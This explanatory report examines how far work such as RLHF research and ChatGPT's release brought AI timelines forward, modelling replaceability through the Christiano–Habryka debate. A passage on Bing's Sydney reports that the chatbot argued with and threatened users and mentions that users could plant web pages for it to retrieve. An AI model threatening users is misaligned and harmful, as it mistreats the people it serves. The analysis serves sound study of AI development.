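# Would someone else have done it anyway? Replaceability assumptions in estimates of how far AI work moved timelines

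## What it means to say a piece of work brought AI forward by months

The counterfactual acceleration of an outcome is how much earlier it arrives than it would have if a particular person or group had not done a certain piece of work. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the outcome is usually a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can, called powerful AI, transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The work may be a research paper, a career, a product or a whole company. For example, the claim that "ChatGPT brought AGI forward by a month" depends on an assumption, stated or not, about when somebody else would have released something like ChatGPT.

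### Why people ask

Many of the people who built today's AI systems had worried about such systems beforehand. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it wrongly. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 and gave safety as their reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been discussing the danger of superintelligence since 2013, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. These two companies now make the most capable AI systems, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported in September.

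Much of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training a model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and the program playing the game or controlling the robot then trained to get high scores from that network. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to write a scoring rule for by hand. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, presented the method as a step towards getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

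GPT-3 is a language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and found that it could often do a new task when given a few examples. OpenAI then combined the two lines of work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own, and used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Human judges preferred its answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free chatbot and said it had trained it with InstructGPT's methods, starting from a successor to GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2022).

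Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both the 2017 RLHF paper and the GPT-3 paper before helping to found Anthropic. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) credits its founding team with leading the effort to train GPT-3. It accepts that safety research must not end up speeding the deployment of dangerous technology, and gives this kind of concern as the reason Anthropic generally does not publish its work on raw capabilities. It also mentions a continuing argument among people concerned with AI safety over whether RLHF was "really" safety research, since it also makes money, and takes the position that it was.

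Developers of this sort often defend their work by saying that progress is inevitable and that they are the people best suited to build the technology safely. Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* reports both this defence and the hostility it attracts. The claim that progress is inevitable is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same work if the actual person or group had not. Even people who broadly share a worldview disagree widely about replaceability. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days, while a critic in the comments credited ChatGPT alone with 8 to 16 weeks.

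Whether a few weeks matter depends on how much time is left. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in late 2026 most people in the AI safety community thought the extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports Amodei's argument that an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, if researchers spend the time on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). On that view, an acceleration of several months does real harm and one of several days does little, so it is worth knowing which of the two a given piece of work caused.

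### Waiting time and pass-through

Written out, counterfactual acceleration is a difference between two dates:

A = (arrival date without the work) − (arrival date with the work)

Nobody can observe the first date, and for powerful AI nobody has yet observed the second. A direct estimate of A is therefore mostly a guess, so it helps to split A into two quantities that are a little easier to think about.

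One is the *waiting time*, D: how long the world would have waited for the result without its actual discoverer. The other is the *pass-through*, p: the fraction of a delay in that result that becomes a delay in the final outcome. Then

A = D × p

Suppose the roof tiles for a new house arrive ten days late. If nobody could do anything until the roof was on, the family moves in ten days late and p is 1. If the electrician needed nine of those days anyway, the family moves in one day late and p is 0.1. For a result such as RLHF, p is low if something else, such as the supply of chips, was limiting progress, or if another technique would have done nearly the same job in the meantime. Christiano thinks imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, would have done that job. The value of p can also exceed 1, because a product that draws new money and researchers into the field could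 bring the outcome forward by more than the product's own head start.

An estimator who thinks a rival would soon have found a technique almost as good can count that technique as the same result, which shortens D, or as a different result that would have partly made up for the missing one, which lowers p. Doing both discounts for the same substitute twice.

The waiting time in turn depends on the *rediscovery rate*, λ: the chance per year that someone else produces the result, given that nobody has yet. If λ is constant, the average wait is 1/λ years, or

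D = 12/λ months

A rediscovery rate of 2 a year, for example, gives an average wait of six months. The simplest way to build up λ is to count the rivals able to do the work, k, and multiply by the yearly chance that each of them does it, h:

λ = k × h

Suppose five rivals could do the work, so k = 5, and each has a yearly chance of 0.2 of doing it. Then λ = 5 × 0.2 = 1 a year, and D = 12/1 = 12 months. If a tenth of any delay passes through to the final outcome, p = 0.1 and A = 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 months, or a little over five weeks. These inputs are hypothetical, so the 1.2 months is useful only as a baseline for seeing what happens when an input changes.

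λ is a rate, so a λ of 1 a year does not guarantee that somebody succeeds within the year. The chance that nobody has succeeded after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>, which for λ = 1 is 37% after one year, 14% after two and 5% after three. The 12 months is an average that a few very long waits pull upward; half the time the wait would be shorter than about eight months. The 1.2 months is also an average, and the true figure for any one discovery could be much higher or lower.

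The model also rests on two assumptions that are convenient and probably false.

This model uses a constant rate λ, so a world that has already waited three years still has, on average, 12 months to go, as it did on the first day. It leaves out partial progress and the growth of rivals. But AI laboratories have grown a great deal, and a technique that interested few people in 2017 may interest many more once there are products to sell. Christiano makes a similar point when he writes that RLHF became "increasingly overdetermined" as time went on. A result is overdetermined when several independent causes were each about to produce it. In the terms used here, he thinks λ was rising, which makes the wait shorter than the early value of λ would suggest.

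In the model, the rivals are also independent, so five of them count as five separate chances. But real laboratories read the same papers and hire each other's staff. If all five reject an idea for the same reason, they are closer to one rival than to five. Anthropic had its own RLHF work before ChatGPT came out, but, as the same critic of Christiano pointed out, a substantial part of its staff had come from OpenAI, so it is doubtful evidence of what an unconnected laboratory would have done.

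### What the estimator imagines away

Every estimate of this kind compares what happened with what would have happened without the *unit removed*, which may be one paper, one person, one laboratory or a whole community. The choice of unit changes the answer considerably, because k includes only the rivals who are left.

The more we imagine removing from the history of RLHF, the longer the technique would have been delayed. Without the 2017 paper, its six authors could still have written something similar a few months later. Without Christiano, the other five would remain, as would Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017. By Christiano's account, Irving was the more convinced of the two that language models were the right place to apply RLHF, and in 2018 Irving started a larger team to do it. Removing OpenAI would also remove Irving, the computers and the money. Removing everyone who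 came to AI out of concern for its risks might remove most of the people then working on RLHF.

This is why figures for different units do not add up. A commenter under Christiano's post gave the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each gets credit for the whole company, so the two credits add up to twice the company. Overdetermined results produce the opposite error. If two laboratories are each a week away from the same result, removing either one delays it by at most a week, and each can truthfully say that it hardly mattered. Removing both might delay the result by years. The AI safety company Conjecture argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that if every safety researcher reasons that others would do the work shortly afterwards, their small accelerations "quickly add up". An estimate for one person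 may therefore be correct and still be no guide to the effect of that person's whole community.

The estimator also has to decide what counts as the same result. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that others had already considered the basic approach, and that their own contribution was to make it work at the scale of modern deep learning. If the result is the idea, it already existed and the waiting time is zero. If the result is a working demonstration, or a chatbot that millions of people want to use, the waiting time starts at a different date and different rivals could have produced it. They must also specify which later outcome was brought forward. Christiano gives separate guesses for how far the public's noticing of AI was brought forward and how far AGI was.

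The most common remark in the debate, "it would have happened anyway", only bears on the size of A once it comes with a date, or at least a rate. Almost nobody thinks the world would have gone without RLHF forever, and the remark is true whether a rival would have produced it six weeks later or six years later. With p at 0.1, a six-week delay implies an acceleration of about four days, and a six-year delay implies about seven months. The same applies to money. One participant in the discussion under Christiano's post suggested that, rather than crediting ChatGPT with $10 billion of new investment in AI, it would be more reasonable to ask how many dollars it moved, and how far forward in time.

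### Where a value for λ comes from

λ describes something that did not happen, so nobody can look it up. Estimators fall back on three sources.

The history of discovery is the broadest of them. A discovery that two or more people or teams make independently is called a *multiple*, and one that only a single person or team makes is a *singleton*. If multiples are common and the discoverers tend to finish close together, λ is probably high for discoveries in general, and anyone who claims a low value for RLHF needs a specific reason.

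Lead times between rival laboratories are a closer comparison. A *lead time* is the observed gap between one laboratory reaching a capability and a rival reaching it. This gap usually understates the waiting time, because the rival had seen the first laboratory succeed and so knew that the capability was possible and roughly how to achieve it, which it would not have known without the first laboratory.

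The supply of talent matters mainly for k and h. If OpenAI could have hired someone about as good for Christiano's job, removing him changes little. Evidence about the supply of talent is more useful for estimating the effect of individuals and small teams than that of a laboratory, since removing a laboratory also removes its funding, its computers and the jobs that drew people into the work.

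## The view that others would soon have done the work

Paul Christiano has made the most detailed case that little would have changed without his own work on RLHF. He did that work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, so he has an interest in the answer, and he grants that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own research. He also knows better than almost anyone how the work went and who else might have done it. He published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, about eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. It is mainly about whether RLHF research did more good than harm, and only a short part covers replaceability. Most of his numbers are in the comments and in a footnote he added much later.

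Much of Christiano's case is that if RLHF matters a great deal for making AI profitable, companies would have developed it for the profit, and if it does not, the field would have lost little by going without it. He thinks a world without RLHF would most likely be one where cruder methods work just as well, and he does not expect such a world to come about "from no one trying".

### Imitation learning as a substitute

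In early 2023 Christiano thought that imitation learning worked nearly as well as RLHF, that other rough techniques could fix many of the obvious problems, and that the choice between them made little difference to AI companies' income at the time.

Christiano's evidence came partly from two of OpenAI's developer models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. According to commenters who had read OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI trained the 002 model to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and the 003 model by reinforcement learning on a learned reward, as in InstructGPT. Both started from GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, so comparing them isolates the effect of RLHF better than comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT does. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested "real but modest" effects. One commenter, who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year, had noticed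 a big improvement between GPT-3 and the 002 model and a much less clear one between 002 and 003. Another had run small Turing tests on the 002 model, found the results unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was obviously better at dialogue.

This comparison probably understates what the field would have lost without RLHF research. The 002 model also learned from people's ratings of its outputs, and one commenter argued that training a model on its own best-rated answers is a kind of reinforcement learning. Without the RLHF team, some of that training might not have happened either. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may also care more about its worst answers than its average ones. Several commenters believed that Microsoft had trained its Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, without RLHF, and Sydney's bad behavior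 in public became an argument against Christiano. Another commenter attributed this behavior to poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that even the 002 model did not.

Christiano thinks RLHF had little to do with ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy for them to try, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thinks the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues instead of using RLHF.

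### RLHF when it started to matter

Christiano does not claim that anyone else was about to write the 2017 paper. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they were not interested in the deeper problems with it. In mid-2017 he and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried RLHF on an older type of language model, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up.

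He argues that as language models improved in the years that followed, RLHF became easier to do and more worth doing, which would have drawn other people in. He wrote in a comment that OpenAI was working on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and that "it would have got done later when it mattered".

On this view the waiting time could be long and the acceleration still small. Suppose nobody else would have tried the method before GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, and that from then on the rediscovery rate was 2 a year. Somebody would then have produced it, on average, around the end of 2020, which makes D about three and a half years, or 42 months. But for the first three of those years there was no product for the delay to hold up. If only the last six months counted, p would be 6/42, or about 0.14, and A would be six months at most. (These are made-up inputs, and Christiano does not give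 a rediscovery rate.)

The project's history gives some reason to doubt that a rival could have started in 2020 and finished within months. Irving's language-model team started in 2018, built a good deal of infrastructure, and completed its first project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which wrote a follow-up paper before the method seemed ready for production. InstructGPT came out in 2022. Christiano had originally hoped to have a language-model version in the first half of 2018, a plan he says was about 2.5 times too optimistic.

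On the other hand, a late starter would have had much better models to work with. Christiano writes that most of the follow-up work to RLHF did not work very well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working afterwards. He had expected some methods, such as having AI systems debate each other or break a task into parts, to give interesting results on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considers this the most compelling argument that his early work did not have much impact, since safety researchers could have waited and done something else in the meantime. It also suggests that rivals who waited would have caught up faster than one would expect from OpenAI's own pace.

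For ChatGPT, Christiano named John Schulman as a likely replacement. He believed Schulman's team at OpenAI had built it. Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning, and Christiano thought he would have moved to language models after GPT-3 whether or not RLHF existed, and would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". This argument works fairly well for a world without Christiano, but it doesn't address a world without OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, his main critic in the comments, also objected that Schulman shared the safety motive and was hardly independent of Christiano.

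### A small share of the people

The argument so far depends on details of RLHF. Christiano also makes a general argument, which he thinks should set our expectations before we look at any particular case. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, and they are not trying to speed it up. AI research also has diminishing returns to simultaneous effort, so when many people are already working on related problems, removing a few of them slows the field by less than their share of the headcount. Whatever safety researchers add to AI capabilities by accident should therefore be a small part of total progress.

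Christiano had reasoned in much the same way before ChatGPT existed. In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, a forum reader asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the long-term future and to explain how. One possibility he listed was that his alignment work had significantly hastened dangerous AI, but he did not think this very likely. He wrote that even if he worked full-time on pushing the field forward, he would be "a small part of that effort", and he was not trying to push it forward. He contributed a much larger share of the work that would suffer if AI came sooner. He also doubted that people often change the world a great deal by accident, because doing so on purpose usually takes a lot of effort.

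A reader replied that the safety community might contribute more than its size would imply. If its members are broadly right about AI, they are right about some important things that most researchers are getting wrong, and a few people with a correct view of where the field is going can contribute as much as a much larger group without one. The reader added that Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to everyone else. This seems to me the best objection to estimating the community's contribution from its size, since by Christiano's own account, most researchers in 2017 were uninterested in a method that the whole industry later adopted.

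A commenter in 2023 argued that most machine-learning researchers are making local progress on their own problems rather than trying to build AGI, so they should not all count in the denominator when calculating the safety researchers' share. The commenter also thought capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. Christiano answered that if progress on capabilities is easy, it is easy for everyone, which leaves the safety researchers' share unchanged. He did not respond to the point about the denominator.

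The commenter also found it suspicious that GPT and RLHF had both begun as alignment strategies and both turned out to be so useful for capabilities. Christiano said this was false. Ordinary researchers working on language at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT. Generative pre-training, in which a network learns to predict text before being trained for a particular task, was a natural use of transformers, and Radford introduced it at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment. The commenter checked and agreed.

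These examples support the claim that people without a safety motive produce major advances, but they are weaker evidence about timing. Radford worked at OpenAI, which people worried about AI had helped to found, so a counterfactual without the safety community may have to exclude OpenAI too. Christiano also allows an important exception, since he thinks the best argument that safety-minded people did harm concerns their part in training large language models, not RLHF.

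His estimate for his own work includes both. He "wildly" guessed that his involvement in RLHF and in early language-model training put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Four years is about 1,460 days, so 0.2% to 0.4% is about three to six days, which fits his view that he may have shortened timelines by a few days. This comparison assumes that a day gained in 2018 makes powerful AI arrive a day sooner. That would be right if each advance could start only after the previous one, but if chips or money later limited progress, some of the gain would disappear.

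### From money to weeks

Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT came out of a disagreement with Habryka, who had proposed treating ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano at first called this unreasonable. He argued that ChatGPT had such a large effect because people greatly underestimated what language models could do, and that something would soon have corrected this, probably the release of GPT-4.

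He also complained that estimates of this kind add up to far more than there is to explain. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising success of transformers all affected how much money went into AI, and if each of them gets credit on Habryka's scale, the total becomes absurd. But he later corrected himself in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, it is their variances that add up, not the sizes of their effects. If investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by about $10 billion, because

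100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²

So ChatGPT could have moved investment by $10 billion even if many other things mattered just as much.

The two of them came closer together once Habryka explained that he put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion. Ten billion is 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he would probably agree to a rise of that size. He then made three guesses:

- A 2–5% rise in total investment could bring AGI forward by 1–2 weeks.
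- If the rise lasted for only a single year, the effect would be less than a week.
- If OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT, AGI would have come 1–4 weeks later, all things considered.

He gave no formula for the conversion. The answer depended, he wrote, on how fast investment was already growing, how much of that growth would have happened regardless, how steeply returns diminish, and how much progress depends on people. A rough calculation can at least show whether 1–2 weeks is a sensible size. If investment grows by a fraction g each year, a lasting rise of x takes it to a level that it would otherwise have reached T years later, where

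T = ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g)

| Yearly growth in investment | 2% rise | 5% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
| 100% | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| 200% | 0.9 weeks | 2.3 weeks |

These figures are based on the assumption that money is the only constraint on AI progress. Suppose instead that investment doubles every year and only half of the head start survives, because extra money cannot train researchers or build chip factories any faster. The middle row then falls to about 0.7–1.8 weeks, close to Christiano's range. But other plausible growth rates and discounts would give anything from a few days to six weeks, and he does not say which he had in mind.

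In the single-year case, $10 billion covers about one week of spending at $500 billion a year, or 2.6 weeks at $200 billion a year. If spending has quadrupled by the time powerful AI is close, the same sum covers less than a week.

These estimates are sensitive to total investment. Another commenter thought Habryka's figure was much too high and guessed that the major companies would invest around $50 billion in total in 2023. If that were all the investment, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% rise, and with investment doubling every year the formula would give almost 14 weeks instead of 1.5 to 3.7.

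The step from investment to the final 1–4 weeks is also a judgement, and Christiano said he had not thought about it much. ChatGPT's other accelerating effects should push the figure up, and he suggested that one of them, the arrival of more people in the field, might matter more than investment. Replaceability, which he called "a huge correction term", should push it down, because some of the $10 billion would have arrived a little later anyway. If GPT-4 would otherwise have drawn the same attention on its actual release date in March 2023, ChatGPT brought that attention forward by about 15 weeks, and an acceleration of 1–4 weeks would imply a pass-through of roughly 0.07 to 0.27. That seems reasonable for a burst of publicity, but it assumes that OpenAI would still have released GPT-4 on schedule, since the estimate removes only ChatGPT and not OpenAI itself.

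### Does replaceable mean neutral?

One commenter objected that if others would have done RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did neither good nor harm. If others would not have done it, the commenter argued, the work was harmful because it advanced capabilities.

Christiano rejected both halves of the commenter's argument. He argued that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters even if somebody would eventually have done it. By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would also have no effect on AGI, since people would have done that for other purposes. Christiano thinks that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anything has is to make things happen sooner. He also argued that if the work did cause harm, the harm has to be weighed against the benefits, since most things have some bad effects.

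I think he is right about this, but the reply limits how he can use replaceability. If he discounts the harm from RLHF because it was coming anyway, he has to discount the good it did too. He needs the same work to have moved safety research forward by more than it moved capabilities. His account gives a reason to expect this, since safety researchers could start on the problems beyond RLHF as soon as they had a working version, in 2018 or 2019, while companies had little use for it until their models improved. His 2021 point about shares also helps. If he supplied, say, 5% of the progress in alignment and 0.3% of the progress in capabilities, work that brought both forward could still leave safety better prepared, though nobody knows how large his share of alignment progress was.

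He also expects the field to make up part of any delay. He thinks that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Spending would likewise have grown later but from a lower base, so he would much rather live in a world where training a transformative system costs $10 billion than one where it costs $1 billion. He thinks these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down by avoiding RLHF. He is claiming partly that p is low and partly that a sudden advance is more dangerous than a gradual one, which would matter even if p were 1.

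Not everyone accepts this view. Nielsen (2025) still argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

### Which of these claims evidence can test

Several of Christiano's premises can be checked against evidence. If others would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable, laboratories with no connection to OpenAI should have had something similar soon after GPT-3, or have built it quickly once they wanted it. If he was easy to replace, there should have been more people able to do the work than jobs doing it. Researchers can also compare imitation learning with RLHF directly, if they start from the same model and use the same amount of human labour for each.

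The conversion from dollars to weeks is much harder to check. Nobody will be able to compare when AGI arrives with when it would have arrived with 2% less investment, or measure how much of a delay the field would later have made up.

Christiano traced the disagreement to a difference that goes beyond AI. He told Habryka that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while Habryka tends to think that things are "more contingent and random". He finds Habryka's way of assigning credit implausible for other technologies too. If Christiano is right about technology in general, separate teams should often have made the same discovery at about the same time.

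## The view that the work would have come much later

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published his defence of RLHF, saw little sign that anyone unconnected with Christiano had been about to do the work. In his reply in early 2023, a couple of months after ChatGPT's release, he wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and gave it at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact.

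Christiano objected that GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, was significantly more capable than GPT-3. Habryka still thought that this improvement had attracted much less investment than the later step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. He also doubted that OpenAI could have got the same result from good example dialogues. He argued that these would have been harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over details such as keeping the model away from controversial remarks. He considered such remarks the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, while Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because their models were far weaker.

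### Two and a half years without a rival

Habryka's most direct evidence on replaceability is that no other laboratory focused on capabilities set up its own RLHF pipeline between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. The gap was about two and a half years, from mid-2020 to the end of November 2022, rather than the year and a half he gave. The longer gap helps his argument.

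If the rediscovery rate λ was constant, the chance that no rival would have built a pipeline in t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>:

| λ (per year) | Average wait | No rival in 1.5 years | No rival in 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 48 months | 69% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 47% | 29% |
| 1 | 12 months | 22% | 8% |
| 2 | 6 months | 5% | 0.7% |

A rate of 2 a year is very hard to reconcile with two and a half years in which nothing happened. A rate of 0.5 or less fits well enough, and it implies an average wait of two years or more. The rivals only had to want to use the method, since OpenAI and DeepMind had published it in 2017.

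But Christiano's account also predicts that rivals would do little work on RLHF while it had no commercial value. If λ was close to zero until somebody showed that a chatbot could make money, and high afterwards, the absence of a rival system before ChatGPT is weak evidence of how long the wait would have lasted from then on. The calculation also assumes Habryka is right that no rival had such a system, but laboratories do not announce everything they build.

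He wanted to see RLHF teams "not directly downstream" of Christiano's involvement, so he excluded Schulman and Anthropic, and he might have discounted a DeepMind system because Geoffrey Irving had moved there. That test is sensible if the counterfactual removes the whole safety community. If it removes only Christiano, then Schulman and Anthropic were real rivals, and leaving them out makes k too small.

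Habryka also remembered the debate going differently before ChatGPT. For two years he had been arguing that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled his opponents replying that their work on it mattered to safety partly because it might well not happen without them, rather than that others would do it anyway. He remembered Christiano arguing that if RLHF were commercially important, more people working on capabilities would already be doing it, though he allowed that he might be misremembering. Christiano replied that he had always thought somebody would do RLHF sooner or later, and that the value lay in doing it earlier so that work on the next problem could start. This is consistent with what he wrote elsewhere, but he gave no date for "sooner or later".

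### How ChatGPT became 8 to 16 weeks

Habryka's estimate that ChatGPT led to $10 billion in AI investment began as a guess based on an arms race between Google and Microsoft and on OpenAI's rising valuation. When Christiano called it unreasonable, Habryka checked it with a rough calculation. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and most of the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that investment varies by about 50% between years, and that half of this variation depends on which products take off. The variation due to products would then be $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of it to reach $10 billion.

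He thought this was about right for what he considered by far the biggest AI product in years, and said even 40% would not seem crazy. When analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

He then argued that these dollars would speed up AGI more than ordinary AI spending. He had long guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent trying to build it. Much of the money that followed ChatGPT would go towards building AGI, so he counted each of these dollars as 3–5 ordinary AI dollars, though he was very unsure of the numbers.

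We can work out what this multiplier requires. Let f be the share of the new money that goes towards AGI and f₀ the share of existing AI investment that does. Then

multiplier = (0.1 + 0.9f) / (0.1 + 0.9f₀)

If f₀ is 5%, a multiplier of 3–5 needs between 37% and 69% of the new money to go towards AGI. That is a lot, but possible if most of it went to a few leading laboratories. If f₀ is 15%, the multiplier cannot exceed about 4.3, even if every new dollar went towards AGI. (Habryka did not give a value for either share.)

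Christiano guessed that a lasting 2–5% rise in investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Multiplying by 3–5 gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more drastically, which brought his estimate to 8–16 weeks. Much of the difference between his estimate and Christiano's 1–4 weeks therefore comes from how much the investment sped up AGI and how bad the race might get. Both are questions about pass-through and don't depend on when someone else would have released a chatbot.

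The two of them may still disagree about that date. GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If it would have drawn the same attention, 8–16 weeks implies a pass-through of roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so half or more of the delay would have had to carry through to AGI. If GPT-4 would have drawn less attention without ChatGPT before it, the delay would have been longer than 15 weeks, and a lower pass-through would be enough. In a world without RLHF, as opposed to one where OpenAI only held ChatGPT back, GPT-4 would also have been a different product.

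### Sydney as a test of the next-best method

Microsoft released Sydney, the chatbot in its search engine Bing, in February 2023, and it soon became notorious for arguing with and threatening users. Habryka saw it as a trial of what companies would have used without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". He argued that if Microsoft had trained Sydney on example conversations alone, then RLHF was what made such a chatbot commercially viable. He also predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it, and was willing to bet that more training on examples would leave Sydney making substantially worse errors than ChatGPT.

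Habryka got his account of Sydney's training from the writer Gwern Branwen, who was working from outside Microsoft. Willison quoted Branwen's theory in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* and said it matched some of his own suspicions. Branwen thought OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of an advanced model but not its RLHF code or its years of human feedback. ChatGPT had been out for only about two and a half months, which he considered far too short a time to rebuild all that and fit it into a search engine. Also, when a Microsoft manager publicly described the safety work on the chatbot, she talked about fine-tuning and automatically classifying bad conversations but did not mention RLHF.

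Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4, as Branwen had guessed. The claim that Microsoft skipped RLHF is still an inference, though a good one.

Even if Branwen was right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in several other ways:

- Microsoft was in a hurry. Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, thought that events had borne out the warnings OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft before the launch.
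- Sydney's habit of repeating itself suggests that Microsoft trained it badly. According to one commenter, Google's chatbot LaMDA did not do this in early 2022, although Google had trained it without RLHF.
- Sydney could search the web, which let users plant pages for it to find. Its searches also brought up news stories about its own bad behaviour, and Branwen thought that reading them encouraged more of it.

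Any of these could explain part of what went wrong, so Sydney is weak evidence about how well imitation learning works when a company does it carefully. "Economically unviable" also seems too strong. According to Roach, Microsoft limited how many responses a user could get in one session, then slowly relaxed the limit as it refined the model. But as Branwen argued, the average quality of a model's answers may be a poor guide to how it will hold up against people who are trying to break it. A company with a reputation to protect cares a great deal about withstanding such attempts.

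Sydney may be better evidence of how long the delay would have been. Microsoft had the money, the model and a chief executive determined to beat Google, but according to Branwen it still could not put together an RLHF pipeline before the launch. He thought even six months would have been a short time to build one, given that OpenAI and DeepMind had been working on such methods since 2016 or 2017. If he was right, a company starting from nothing would probably have needed more than half a year after deciding it wanted RLHF. But Microsoft could also expect OpenAI to do the work for it, and a rival without such a partner would have had more reason to start early.

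### Why a useful idea can lie around

Conjecture replied to Christiano three weeks after his post with a more general argument. Conjecture argued that markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete hard, and that machine learning lacked this competition. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and they were under little commercial pressure before ChatGPT. An idea could therefore be useful, and obvious to some people, even if nobody was about to act on it. In this report's notation, both k and h were small. Conjecture accepted that somebody might have developed RLHF eventually, but denied that this is true of advances in general.

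Conjecture gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It said that a small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on language models, knew about this technique for a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then began training their models to write out their reasoning, and the models improved significantly.

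The example supports Conjecture because it shows that a long time can pass before anybody with a large model uses a discovery. It also supports Christiano, because people made the discovery easily, while playing with a game. Counterfactual acceleration depends on when a well-funded laboratory takes up the idea, so somebody who only counts how often people have an idea will tend to underestimate the wait.

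Conjecture also rejected Christiano's claim that slower progress now would lead to faster progress later. It answered that finding out early what existing models can do itself advances capabilities, because laboratories build what they learn into the next model. It added that there is much more money and prestige in advancing AI than in making it safe, so people will find arguments for advancing it more quickly, and that any one group can go ahead without the others' agreement. For both reasons, it wanted the case for such work to be overwhelming rather than plausible. That is an argument for caution, and it gives no reason to think that others would have taken longer to do the work.

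### Whether a head start grows

According to Conjecture, small gains also matter more when they come early, because progress looks exponential until a line of research runs out. A slight push near the start can therefore bring dangerous AI significantly closer.

The gap does grow in this way, but the time saved does not. The formula that converted extra investment into time, T = ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g), also works for capability, where x is the boost and g is the yearly growth rate.

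If capability doubles every year and the work raises it by x = 5%, the world without the work is T = 3.7 weeks behind. After ten years, capability and the capability gap between the two worlds are both about a thousand times larger, but the delay is still only 3.7 weeks.

The work can bring AGI forward by more than the original head start only if it changes the growth rate. A 1% faster rate would save about five weeks if AGI were otherwise ten years away, and about one week if it were two years away. So timing matters for work that permanently speeds up the field, for instance by drawing in money and people that would otherwise have stayed out. This effect is more plausible for ChatGPT than for the 2017 paper.

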